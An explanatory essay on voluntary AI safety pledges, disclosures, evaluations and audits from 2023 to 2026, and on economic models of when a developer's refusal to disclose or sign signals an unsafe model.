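# When Opting Out of Voluntary AI Safety Practices Becomes a Signal of Guilt

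## Voluntary AI safety practices and the ways to stay out of them

Voluntary AI safety practices are steps that developers (the companies that train and release advanced AI models) take without a legal requirement, either to make their models safer or to let others judge how safe they are. A developer may sign a pledge, publish its test results, or let outsiders examine a model before release, or it may refuse. As more developers take part, refusal attracts more notice, and people may conclude that a company that stays out has something to hide. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, which means concluding from someone's silence or refusal that the hidden facts are bad. If the suspicion or a penalty for refusing becomes serious enough, the practice becomes de facto mandatory, meaning that companies have no realistic choice but to take part even though the law leaves it optional.

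Two pledges from autumn 2026 show how hard it can be to interpret a missing signature. On 29 September, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed. Six weeks later Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) does not list Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI among the signatories, although all four had signed in Washington. Amazon appears on neither list. Anyone who treated a missing signature as a sign of guilt would have suspected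 Microsoft in October and cleared it in November, and would have cleared Google in October and suspected it in November, without learning anything about either company's models.

### What the practices involve and who can check them

Voluntary practices come in four kinds: commitments, disclosures, evaluations by outsiders before release, and audits.

A commitment is a public promise about future conduct. An early and influential example is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a list of eight promises that the Biden administration obtained from companies in 2023. Signers agreed, among other things, to red-team their models (have testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour), to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can copy to obtain the model itself), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish a report on each significant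 new release. Anyone can check whether a company signed, but some promises are easier to check than others. Outsiders can see when a report is missing, while only people inside the company know who has access to the weights. It is hard to imagine what finding would show that a company had failed to "prioritize research on societal risks".

Disclosures are information that a developer publishes about its models or its own procedures. A model card (some companies call it a system card) comes out with a model and describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities the company will test for in the future and what it will do if it finds them. Under the White House list, reports on individual models should include the safety evaluations, the weaknesses that limit what the model is fit for, its effects on fairness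 and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Any reader can notice that a part is missing, but confirming what was published is much harder, since repeating a test may take expertise, money and access to a version of the model that the public never gets. The White House text also lets companies leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is sensible, because such findings could help someone make a weapon, but it means that readers can't tell whether a gap reflects prudence or concealment.

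In an evaluation before release, people from outside the company test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. The 2023 signers promised to draw on independent experts when red-teaming major releases. The Paris signers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, though only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves the developer considerable discretion. The evaluators can check the model themselves, but everyone else relies on what the evaluators and the developer choose, or have agreed, to make public. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, pointed to two gaps in the 2023 promises. The companies did not say how test results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outsiders would test the version to be released or an earlier one that might still change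 in training. A developer could therefore truthfully report that independent experts had tested its model, even if it released a version they had not tested.

An audit examines the company more than the model: the auditor checks whether the developer has the controls it says it has, and whether they work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the rough outline given in the White House accord of September 2026. The company runs internal controls on its models, an internal team checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them again, and a board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. An auditor with full access can learn things that no reader of a model card could. But the reports go to the board, so the public depends on the company to release them. And because the accord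 sets no timeline, a company that has not yet hired an auditor can say that it still plans to.

Signing a voluntary commitment is the easiest act for outsiders to observe, but it reveals the least about a company's conduct. An audit could reveal a great deal, but mostly to people who have no duty to pass it on. This affects any pressure on developers to take part, because outsiders can only react to what they see.

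### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first round of White House commitments on 21 July 2023. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

A company's obligations depended on which models the commitments covered. According to Ee and O'Brien, the July text covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company behind the leaders could release its best model yet without having to report on it. In the White House's September 2023 version, the promises about particular models apply to any model more powerful than the most advanced one the company has already produced. This closes the gap for companies behind the frontier, although a developer could still release a smaller or cheaper model outside the promises.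 The companies also left open when they would let the public download a model's weights. Ee and O'Brien thought this unsurprising, given that Meta released some of its most advanced models openly and most of the others were reluctant to.

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" refers to the most capable models). The central commitment was that each signer would publish a safety framework before the next summit, stating what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and how it meant to stay below it. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by the policy analyst Wildeford, describes a flurry of new and updated frameworks around that next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They came from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company from the United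 Arab Emirates. A deadline makes it much easier to spot hold-outs, the developers that stay out when most comparable ones take part, because a company that still has no framework after the deadline is an exception and not merely early in its work. The Seoul commitments have kept some standing since, and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them among the efforts it builds on.

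The main pledges and laws, in order:

- July 2023: White House voluntary commitments
- May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul
- February 2025: safety frameworks published around the Paris AI Action Summit
- July 2025: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI
- September 2025: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act
- September 2026: a call by 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing, covered by Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*
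- 29 September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain)
- 9 November 2026: Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Once a law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, withholding one is an offence and no longer a way of opting out. Publishing a framework can therefore be voluntary one year and compulsory the next, or compulsory only for large companies.

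### Declining, joining in part, joining late and breaking a promise

Opting out means openly declining a voluntary practice or never taking it up, and outsiders may not be able to tell which has happened. Microsoft and Amazon had representatives present when the White House accord was put together, so it is fair to say they could have signed. For many other companies, outsiders don't know whether they were invited. Even the list of signers may be uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted ten companies behind the Paris declaration, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch government's version, dated the same day, lists nine, leaving out Sakana AI. Someone using the Dutch list would take Sakana AI for a hold-out, so it is worth confirming that a company refused before asking what its refusal reveals.

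Many companies adopt some voluntary safety practices but not others. Five days after the White House announced its voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the same commitments but were not in the forum at its launch. This did not break the commitments, which only required signers to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and did not specify which one. I suspect partial joining is common partly because it is hard to criticise a company that can point to what it signed.

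Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, ten months after its launch, so they are also an example of joining late. Lateness is ambiguous too, because a signature doesn't show why a company waited. Its lawyers may have been slow, it may have wanted to see whether the practice was useful, or it may have preferred not to take part and given in only when its absence became awkward.

A breach is different because the company breaks a promise it made. Wildeford gives an example from a related field. In 2018, after staff protests, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it accepted a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that suggested a change in policy, and in 2025 it removed the pledge. Whether the contract was a breach is debatable. Removing the pledge was a withdrawal, which is at least visible to the public and puts a company back among those that opt out.

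An observer learns more about a company's trustworthiness from a breach than from a missing signature, but breaches take far more work to find. Comparing a list of signers with a list of leading developers takes a few minutes. Finding out whether a signer did the testing it promised can take months and may require the company's cooperation. Signers have kept the promises they made in 2023 and 2024 unevenly. A developer that dislikes a practice and mainly wants to avoid blame therefore has some reason to sign and do little.

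### Inference and leverage

A voluntary practice can become mandatory in effect in two ways. One is by inference, when people think worse of a company for refusing because of what they believe the refusal reveals. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI suppliers, and only one has published a model card. The hospital's staff suspect that the other supplier got poor test results, so they buy from the first, though nobody has ordered them to. The other supplier loses the sale only because of what the staff believe about results they haven't seen, so the penalty is only as well founded as that belief.

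The other route is leverage, in which a gatekeeper punishes refusal whatever it reveals. A gatekeeper is a buyer, insurer, publisher or government that can deny something valuable to those who stay out. If the hospital has a rule not to buy from any company that hasn't signed a certain pledge, its staff don't need to judge the supplier's test results. The European Union's code of practice and the US framework for testing models before release both raise the question of what consequences governments can attach to a nominally free choice.

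If everyone knew for certain that the hold-out's models were safe, a penalty based on inference would disappear, but one based on leverage would remain because the company still had not signed. The hold-out can therefore answer suspicion with other evidence, such as its own test results or a credible reason for refusing, but it can satisfy a purchasing rule only by signing.

In practice, inference and leverage mix. Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments carry an implicit threat, because a company that backslides may face both public outrage, which works largely through what people infer, and government action, which is leverage. Courts combine the two as well. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a widespread voluntary practice can help define reasonable care. A court may treat departure from that practice as evidence of carelessness,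 and it can also award damages.

The White House accord has little formal leverage behind it. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcement. Refusing could still be risky for Microsoft and Amazon, because the government buys software and writes export rules, and it could use either to show displeasure. A company may sign for fear of this even if no official makes a threat.

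### Stronger norms or hollow compliance

There are two rival views of what such pressure does. The optimistic one is that it strengthens norms. Wildeford compares AI with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and regulators later built on them. A few companies try a practice, others copy it, governments endorse it in broad terms, and it becomes ordinary good practice. Lawmakers can then require it with some evidence that it works. Pressure on hold-outs speeds this up by bringing in companies that would otherwise save money by waiting. The 2026 accord allows for this path. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line that it may make sense, over time, to turn the accord's steps into law.

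On a pessimistic view, companies respond to pressure by adopting a practice in name without doing what it is meant to secure. Wildeford also sees this danger and calls it "safety washing". Companies can drop a voluntary promise whenever they like, and a developer that cuts corners while its rivals test carefully may reach the market first. Penalising refusal could make matters worse, because a company that would have declined openly might instead sign and change nothing, and the public would lose the one honest piece of information it had. Pledges may also replace law instead of preparing for it. In 2023, Ee and O’Brien left open whether the commitments would help regulation or block it.

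Much of the disagreement depends on how well outsiders can check what a developer does after it joins. If they can see poor testing as easily as a missing signature, a careless company gains little by signing, so pressure to join also pushes companies to test properly. If they can see only the signature, signing is enough to satisfy them. Both answers could be right about different practices, even within a single pledge. The 2023 commitments include both a published report on each major model, which anyone can look for, and limits on staff access to model weights, which almost nobody outside the company can verify.

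## Why silence is read as bad news

A hospital that distrusts an AI supplier for publishing no model card is using an argument that economists have made precise. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved that, under certain conditions, every seller whose product is better than the worst will disclose its quality, so buyers are right to assume that a silent seller's product is among the worst. Economists call this unraveling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Viscusi with an example from labour markets.

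Both proofs concern verifiable disclosure, in which the seller can withhold information but can't falsify it, because the audience can check it. Such information includes a test score that an outside laboratory can confirm, but not a promise to be careful.

### Ten developers and one safety test

Suppose ten developers have each taken the same safety test. Their scores range from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), with one developer at each score. Customers will pay more for a safer model. They know the range of scores but not which developer got which. Publishing a score is free, nobody can fake one, and a developer publishes only if it benefits.

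If nobody publishes, customers value every developer at the average, 5.5. The developers that scored 6 to 10 are worth more than that, so they publish. Customers can now work out that the silent developers scored 5 or less, and the average of those scores is 3. At that valuation the developers at 4 and 5 also do better by publishing, and the process continues:

| Silent developers | What customers think silence is worth | Who publishes next |
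|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

The developer that scores 5 would have preferred that everyone stay silent, because customers would then have slightly overvalued it. It publishes only because the better developers already have, which lowers the average score of those still silent. Even the developer that scores 2 gains by publishing, because customers will pay more if they see a 2 than if they suspect a 1.

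The rounds make the logic easier to follow, but in Grossman's version the buyer works through all the steps at once. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, so the seller gains nothing by being vague. By the same reasoning, a developer that reports only that its model "passed" an internal safety threshold should expect readers to assume that it barely passed.

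### The proof

Grossman deliberately chose a case that favours concealment, in which a single seller will never deal with the buyer again. Suppose the seller would say the same thing, or nothing, whether the product was good or bad. Economists call this pooling, and they call it separating when sellers of good and bad products behave differently. Because the buyer can't tell which product is on offer, the most the buyer will pay is somewhere between the values of the two. But a seller with the good product could get its full value by revealing its quality, and would do so. Pooling therefore can't last, whether sellers make the same statement or stay silent, and only the seller with the worst product has no reason to disclose its quality.

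Milgrom reached the same result with averages. Call the product's quality θ, the seller's private data x, and the seller's report r(x). The seller always has the option of reporting everything, so it will never choose a report that leaves buyers with a lower estimate than the full data would:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x

Here E is the expected value given whatever follows the bar. Rational buyers can be wrong in a particular case but not on average, so both sides of the inequality average to E[θ] over all possible data. Because one side is never smaller than the other, equal averages mean the two sides are equal in every case. Buyers who see only the report therefore reach the same estimate as if they had seen all the data. Concealment could help a seller with bad data only if it hurt some seller with good data, and that seller would disclose.

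Milgrom concluded that if buyers use the evidence they receive, their best response to anything the seller withholds is "extreme skepticism". He had to exclude another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores everything the seller says, the seller has no reason to say anything useful, and neither gains by changing course alone. Milgrom considered this unreasonable because a buyer who receives precise and relevant evidence will want to use it.

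### What has to be true of AI developers

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, many of them strong, and note that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets. Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI.

Silence reliably signals a bad result only if the developer has the information and its audience knows that it does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal evaluations, and they keep much of this to themselves. But outsiders often can't tell whether a company ran a particular test, so a company with a poor result can pass for one that never ran it. Suppose there are twenty developers, two at each level of safety from 1 to 10, and only one of each pair has run a test that reveals its level. The ten that haven't tested have nothing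 to publish. Among the ten that have, those at 5 and above publish and those at 1 to 4 stay silent. Customers can't tell which silent developers have tested, so they value them all at the group's average of about 4.6, which is more than any of those four would get by publishing. The unraveling therefore stops before every developer with a result has published it, and ten of the fourteen silent developers have concealed nothing.

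Disclosure must also be free. Suppose again that all ten developers have run the test, but that publishing costs each of them the equivalent of 2 points. Those at 8 and above publish first, then the developer at 7, then the one at 6. Customers value each of the remaining five at 3. The developer at 5 stays silent because publishing would also leave it with 3 after the cost. Silence is still bad news, but it no longer identifies the worst developer.

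AI developers can have a fair reason to stay silent about their safeguards. A developer could let evaluators see its filter thresholds, the weights of the classifiers that screen requests, and its safety training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that this would allow better-targeted tests, but that leaked details could help attackers get around the protections. Careful developers face that risk as well as careless ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that developers may also be reluctant to share stress-test results that reveal weak safeguards. Embarrassment does not justify silence, because a company that withholds results for that reason is hiding the kind of bad news that customers suspect.

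Grossman warned that his theorem would not hold when disclosure is costly, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive a moderate cost if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. Suppose the worst of the ten developers has a score of −100 instead of 1. The average is then −4.6, so every other developer would give up 2 points to avoid being mistaken for the worst one. This may well fit advanced AI, where some people fear that a careless developer could cause a catastrophe. As that fear grows, developers will give up more to show that it is groundless.

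Disclosure costs also vary between companies, and outsiders can't see them. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that these costs were high on average and differed widely. Managers also volunteered a good deal of bad news, which older models with a single fixed cost can't explain. An AI developer that publishes a poor result may therefore have low disclosure costs, while one that stays silent may have a decent result that would be costly to disclose.

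The audience must be able to check what the developer discloses. Grossman contrasts a diamond seller who states a stone's weight, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor, which nobody can check, partly because nobody knows what "best" means. A refusal rate on a fixed set of dangerous requests is more like the diamond's weight, if someone outside the company can rerun the test. "Our safest model yet" is more like the doctor's claim. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies have an incentive to offer cues of trustworthiness instead of verifiable disclosure, and that users confuse the two. If users trust a boast as much as a test result, a developer with a poor result loses little by withholding it.

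A developer can publish true figures selectively, so checking each one isn't enough. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he admits is extreme. He also worked out a case in which a seller has many pieces of evidence but the buyer can absorb only a few. The seller shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the weakest one shown. Similarly, if a developer ran 50 tests and printed ten in a model card, a reader could assume that the other 40 went no better than the worst of the ten. But the reader would have to know there were 50. A developer that never reveals how many tests it ran can leave out the bad ones without readers noticing. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, expect this sort of behaviour from AI suppliers, which can advertise favourable benchmarks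 while saying little about safety risks.

The argument depends on everyone agreeing on what "better" means. Each of the ten developers had a single score, and all customers preferred a higher one. Real models differ in many ways, and customers want different things. A model that refuses nearly every question about viruses may reassure a government and annoy a vaccine laboratory, so its developer may prefer to tell neither. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several attributes and customers disagree about them, a high-quality firm may stay silent even if disclosure is free. One reason, as Dranove and Jin explain, is that better-informed customers can make firms compete harder on price. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside reviews that a developer hosts, suggests that a standard rating could help readers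 compare developers, as long as the reviews have similar scope and methods. Such a rating would make AI more like the example of the ten developers, though someone would still have to decide what goes into it.

Finally, the audience must notice the silence and reason about it correctly, which takes more than general suspicion. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision maker who knows the relevant variables and the informant's motives may not need competing informants to learn the truth. For a decision maker without that knowledge, competing informants are generally not enough. A government evaluator knows what a complete report looks like, but someone choosing a chatbot may not know that model cards exist, let alone which section is missing from one. A developer that leaves out a section may therefore lose a government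 contract without losing any ordinary subscribers.

Even people who realise that quality varies may judge it badly. Erlei and colleagues had participants decide whether to hand tasks to one of ten simulated AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about quality, participants used the systems too little when poor ones were rare and too much when poor ones were common, and they improved only slightly with practice. The experimenters chose what to hide, so participants had no supplier's refusal to interpret. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that ordinary users reason like Grossman's apple buyers.

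The argument also assumes that the audience already knows how product quality varies across the market. If it doesn't, one firm's disclosure can damage the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. An AI developer could face the same problem. If it announces that its model helps with dangerous requests half as often as rivals' models do, some customers will learn for the first time that all of these models sometimes help.

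### How much a refusal should change anyone's mind

When these assumptions hold only in part, the hold-outs are a mixture of developers with something to hide and developers with some other reason for staying out. An observer then needs to know how likely it is that a given hold-out is unsafe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

P(unsafe | out) = ua / (ua + (1 − u)b)

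In this formula, u is the observer's estimate, before seeing who took part, of the share of developers that are unsafe. Unsafe developers stay out at rate a, and safe developers at rate b. The numerator is the share of all developers that are unsafe and stay out, and the denominator is the share of all developers that stay out, whether safe or unsafe.

Suppose 20 of 100 developers are unsafe (u = 20%), and half of the unsafe ones refuse to take part (a = 50%), as do 5% of the safe ones (b = 5%). That gives 10 unsafe hold-outs and 4 safe ones, so the probability that a hold-out is unsafe is 10 in 14, or 71%, up from 20% before the refusal. If 40% of the safe developers refuse instead, there are 10 unsafe hold-outs and 32 safe ones, and the probability is 10 in 42, or 24%, which is only slightly above the original 20%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers.

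A refusal is strong evidence that a developer is unsafe only if safe developers rarely refuse. Most people who see a refusal ask whether a company with something to hide would refuse, but that question concerns only a, which was 50% in both cases. The difference between the cases came entirely from b. Raising a doesn't strengthen the evidence much either. If every unsafe developer refused and 40% of the safe ones did too, there would be 20 unsafe hold-outs and 32 safe ones, so a hold-out would still more likely be safe than unsafe. Full unraveling is the limiting case, in which safe developers never refuse. Then b is zero, and the formula gives 100% whatever the value of u, as long as some unsafe developers stay out.

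The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that a developer is unsafe start at u to (1 − u), or 1 to 4 in the example, and a refusal multiplies them by a/b. When b is 5%, the multiplier is 10 and the odds become 10 to 4. When b is 40%, the multiplier is only 1.25. An observer who can't estimate either rate can still ask whether unsafe developers are ten times as likely to refuse as safe ones or only slightly more likely.

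How much a refusal reveals also depends on the starting share of unsafe developers. If that share is only 5%, a refusal with the same multiplier of 10 raises the probability that a developer is unsafe to about 34%. That justifies asking the company questions, but it is a poor basis for treating the company as guilty. Taking part doesn't prove that a developer is safe either. In the example with 14 hold-outs, the other 86 developers include 10 of the 20 unsafe ones, so a buyer who deals only with participants lowers the risk of choosing an unsafe developer from 20% to about 12%.

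The value of b also depends on how common the practice is. When a practice is new, most safe developers haven't adopted it, so b is high and staying out reveals little. Once nearly all safe developers take part, b is low and staying out looks much worse. A developer that stays out can therefore come under growing suspicion just because others have joined.

### Test results and pledges

The argument for suspecting a silent developer is strongest for results on a well-known test that comparable companies have run and published. Readers know the test exists and what a good score looks like, and they have reason to think the developer has run it too. If an outside evaluator can confirm the score without exposing anything dangerous, a developer with a good score has little reason to withhold it. Few safe developers will stay silent, so b is low. The inference is weaker if the developer may not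 have run the test, or if publishing the result would help an attacker.

A pledge is different because it contains no hidden fact for the audience to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes the 2023 commitments as statements of what the companies intended to do. A careful developer and a careless one could make the same statement on the day of signing, and nobody could have shown that either was lying. In Grossman's example, a seller with two apples can't claim to have six, whereas a pledge is like letting every seller claim to have 100. The proof depends on the better type separating itself from the worse one, which it can't do here because the worse one can make the same pledge.

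Grossman's remedy for claims that buyers can't check is a warranty. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so the seller promises to pay if it does. That promise is cheaper for the maker of a good car. Most AI pledges include no such payment, but a pledge could also help distinguish careful companies from careless ones if it were more burdensome for the careless ones. Some pledges become easier to check over time, as the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework did once its deadline passed.

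For an ordinary pledge, the meaning of a refusal depends entirely on the two rates in the formula, and there is no general reason to expect a, the rate for unsafe developers, to be much higher than b, the rate for safe ones. If signing has no downside and staying out attracts suspicion, an unsafe developer has as much reason to sign as anyone, perhaps more. If 10% of each group declines, the probability that a hold-out is unsafe stays at 20%. It could even fall if safe developers are more reluctant to promise things they aren't sure they can deliver. If 10% of them decline but only 5% of unsafe ones do, the probability drops to 11%, which makes a refusal weak evidence that the company is safe.

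## When the inference from silence is wrong

Observers can wrongly suspect a developer that opted out for a harmless reason, or fail to suspect one that is hiding a bad result. Nobody has measured either mistake in judgments about AI developers, but economists have modelled both and looked for them in laboratory games and in markets where they could find out what silent sellers had not disclosed.

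### When disclosure is costly

In the example of ten developers with scores from 1 to 10, a publishing cost of 2 points kept five of them silent. The general version of that result goes back to a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, which Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives in a few lines. A firm that discloses its quality, x, receives x minus the cost, c. A firm that stays silent receives whatever the audience thinks silent firms are worth on average. Firms above some threshold T disclose, and the firm exactly at T does equally well either way:

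T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the silent firms average T/2, so T = 2c. A cost of 0.1, or a tenth of the gap between the worst firm and the best, keeps the bottom fifth silent. A cost of 0.3 keeps the bottom 60% silent, including some firms that are better than average. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses, so silence reveals nothing about a firm's quality.

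People who assume the worst about silent firms are most wrong about those just below the threshold. When publishing costs 0.3, for example, the audience values silent developers at 0.3. That is far too low for a developer with a quality of 0.55, but publishing would leave it with only 0.25, so it does better to stay silent and accept the suspicion.

The threshold also depends on how precise the evidence is. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites Verrecchia's later result that, when the cost is fixed, more precise information lowers the threshold because withholding it harms the firm more. A safety test whose result changes with the wording of the questions is not very precise. A developer with a decent score on such a test loses little by keeping it private, so observers should infer less from its silence than from silence about a test that everyone trusts.

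Safe developers may even oppose a disclosure scheme as a whole. Smith points out that disclosure doesn't change the average price firms receive, because the good firms' gains come from the others' losses. Firms therefore lose whatever they spend on disclosure, and would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. A developer that argues against a scheme before it has any results of its own may only want to avoid the expense.

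### When the evidence may not exist

The cost of disclosure can't explain every silence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has the information. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) also studied investors who can't tell whether a manager knows nothing or has bad news, and found that managers disclose only some of the information.

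The example of twenty developers, half of which had never run the test, was one such case. More generally, suppose that developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that each developer has a probability p of holding evidence, such as a completed test, that reveals its quality. Publishing is free. Developers with evidence publish if their quality is above some threshold t and otherwise stay silent. Developers without evidence have to stay silent and can't prove that they have none.

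The silent developers are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all developers has no evidence, and their average quality is ½. A share pt has evidence and conceals it, and their average quality is t/2. The audience values silence at the average of the whole mixture:

value of silence = [(1 − p)·½ + pt·(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so t must equal the value of silence. Setting the two equal and clearing the fraction gives a quadratic equation:

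pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

Substituting t back in also shows that a fraction √(1 − p) of all developers stay silent, and that a fraction 1 − √(1 − p) of those silent developers are concealing a result.

| Chance that a developer has evidence (p) | Developers with evidence stay silent below (t) | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are concealing a result |
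|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of developers have tested, most of the silent ones have nothing to conceal. Even when 90% have tested, almost a third of the silent ones have nothing to conceal. An observer has to be 99% sure that a developer holds a result before there is a 90% chance that its silence conceals one. A developer can also conceal a result without being dangerous. When half have tested, a developer with a quality of 0.4 keeps quiet about a result that is only slightly below average.

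The odds rule for refusals gives the same conclusion. Every developer below the threshold stays silent, so a is 100%. Above it, only developers without evidence stay silent, so b is 1 − p. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that a developer is below the threshold by 2 when p is 50%, by 10 when p is 90% and by 100 when p is 99%.

Smith proves that the threshold in this model always lies below the average, however rarely firms have evidence. So a firm can use uncertainty about whether a test took place to hide a below-average result, but that uncertainty gives it no reason to withhold an above-average one. High disclosure costs do give firms a reason to withhold above-average results.

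For AI, p depends on the test and on the company. A developer whose safety framework says it tests every major model for help with biological weapons has told everyone that the result exists, while a start-up with no published framework has given no such indication. Any developer can run standard questions in an afternoon, but a trial comparing novices with and without the model takes months, and many developers will never have run one. Timing also matters. Smith suggests that this kind of model suits drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times investors can't predict. On the day of a release, a missing result may mean that testers are still writing it up. Six months later that explanation is much weaker, though some developers may have decided not to test at all.

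### When the best developers don't bother

In both models, a firm that has evidence is more willing to disclose it when the result is better. Under countersignalling, the best firms instead stay silent, because they expect other evidence to show their quality and because disclosing would make them look like firms that need to. The idea comes from a 2002 paper by Feltovich, Harbaugh and To. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) explains it using job candidates. An excellent candidate who expects a glowing reference may leave good grades off an application, while a fairly good candidate, who is less sure of the reference, can't risk leaving them off.

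The same thing could happen with AI developers. Suppose audiences value a very safe developer at 10, a middling one at 6 and an unsafe one at 1. The very safe and middling developers can publish a passing result on a basic safety test, but the unsafe one can't. Later an outside reviewer gives an opinion of each developer, which is always good for the very safe one, always bad for the unsafe one, and equally likely to be good or bad for the middling one.

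If only the middling developer publishes, audiences value a published pass at 6. They value a silent developer at 10 if its review is good and at 1 if it is bad. The very safe developer stays silent, since publishing would cut its value from 10 to 6. The middling developer has an even chance of a good review, so silence would be worth 5.5 to it on average, less than the 6 it gets by publishing. All three developers therefore keep to their choices, and someone who read silence as guilt before the reviews came out would wrongly suspect the safest one. If the middling developer's chance of a good review were above about 56%, it would stay silent too, and this pattern would no longer hold.

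Bederson and colleagues looked for this behaviour among restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona. From October 2011, an inspector who arrived for an unannounced routine inspection first asked the manager whether the restaurant would accept a letter grade, from A to D, which the county would post online. If the manager declined, the website said "not participating". The county posted the detailed violations either way, so the researchers could work out the grade of every restaurant that refused. (So could a diner willing to click once more and do some arithmetic.)

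Restaurants refused a grade at 42% of inspections. The rate was 34% where the result was an A, 51% where it was a B and 70% where it was a C or D. Refusal was therefore a bad sign on average, but 49% of the refusers would have received an A. A refusal roughly doubled the odds of a C or D relative to an A, which is a reason to check the list of violations before booking a table, but not to assume that the kitchen is dirty.

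Among the A restaurants, 60% of those with spotless inspections accepted a grade, compared with 67% of those with a few minor violations. A restaurants with better customer reviews and better past inspections were also less likely to accept. The pattern did not appear among restaurants with lower grades. Bederson and colleagues considered whether restaurants refused for fear of an unexpectedly bad grade, but the A restaurants that refused had steadier records than those that accepted. They also found no support for the theory that firms withhold a good result so that people won't expect them to disclose every later one. Countersignalling fitted best, but it explains only a small part of the refusals, because about a third of A restaurants refused and the gap was only 7 percentage points. Some managers were probably out or didn't want to decide on the spot.

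In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To extend the idea by asking what happens if audiences treat boasting about good news as bad news in itself. For example, they note that academic economists avoid calling themselves "Doctor" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course outlines.

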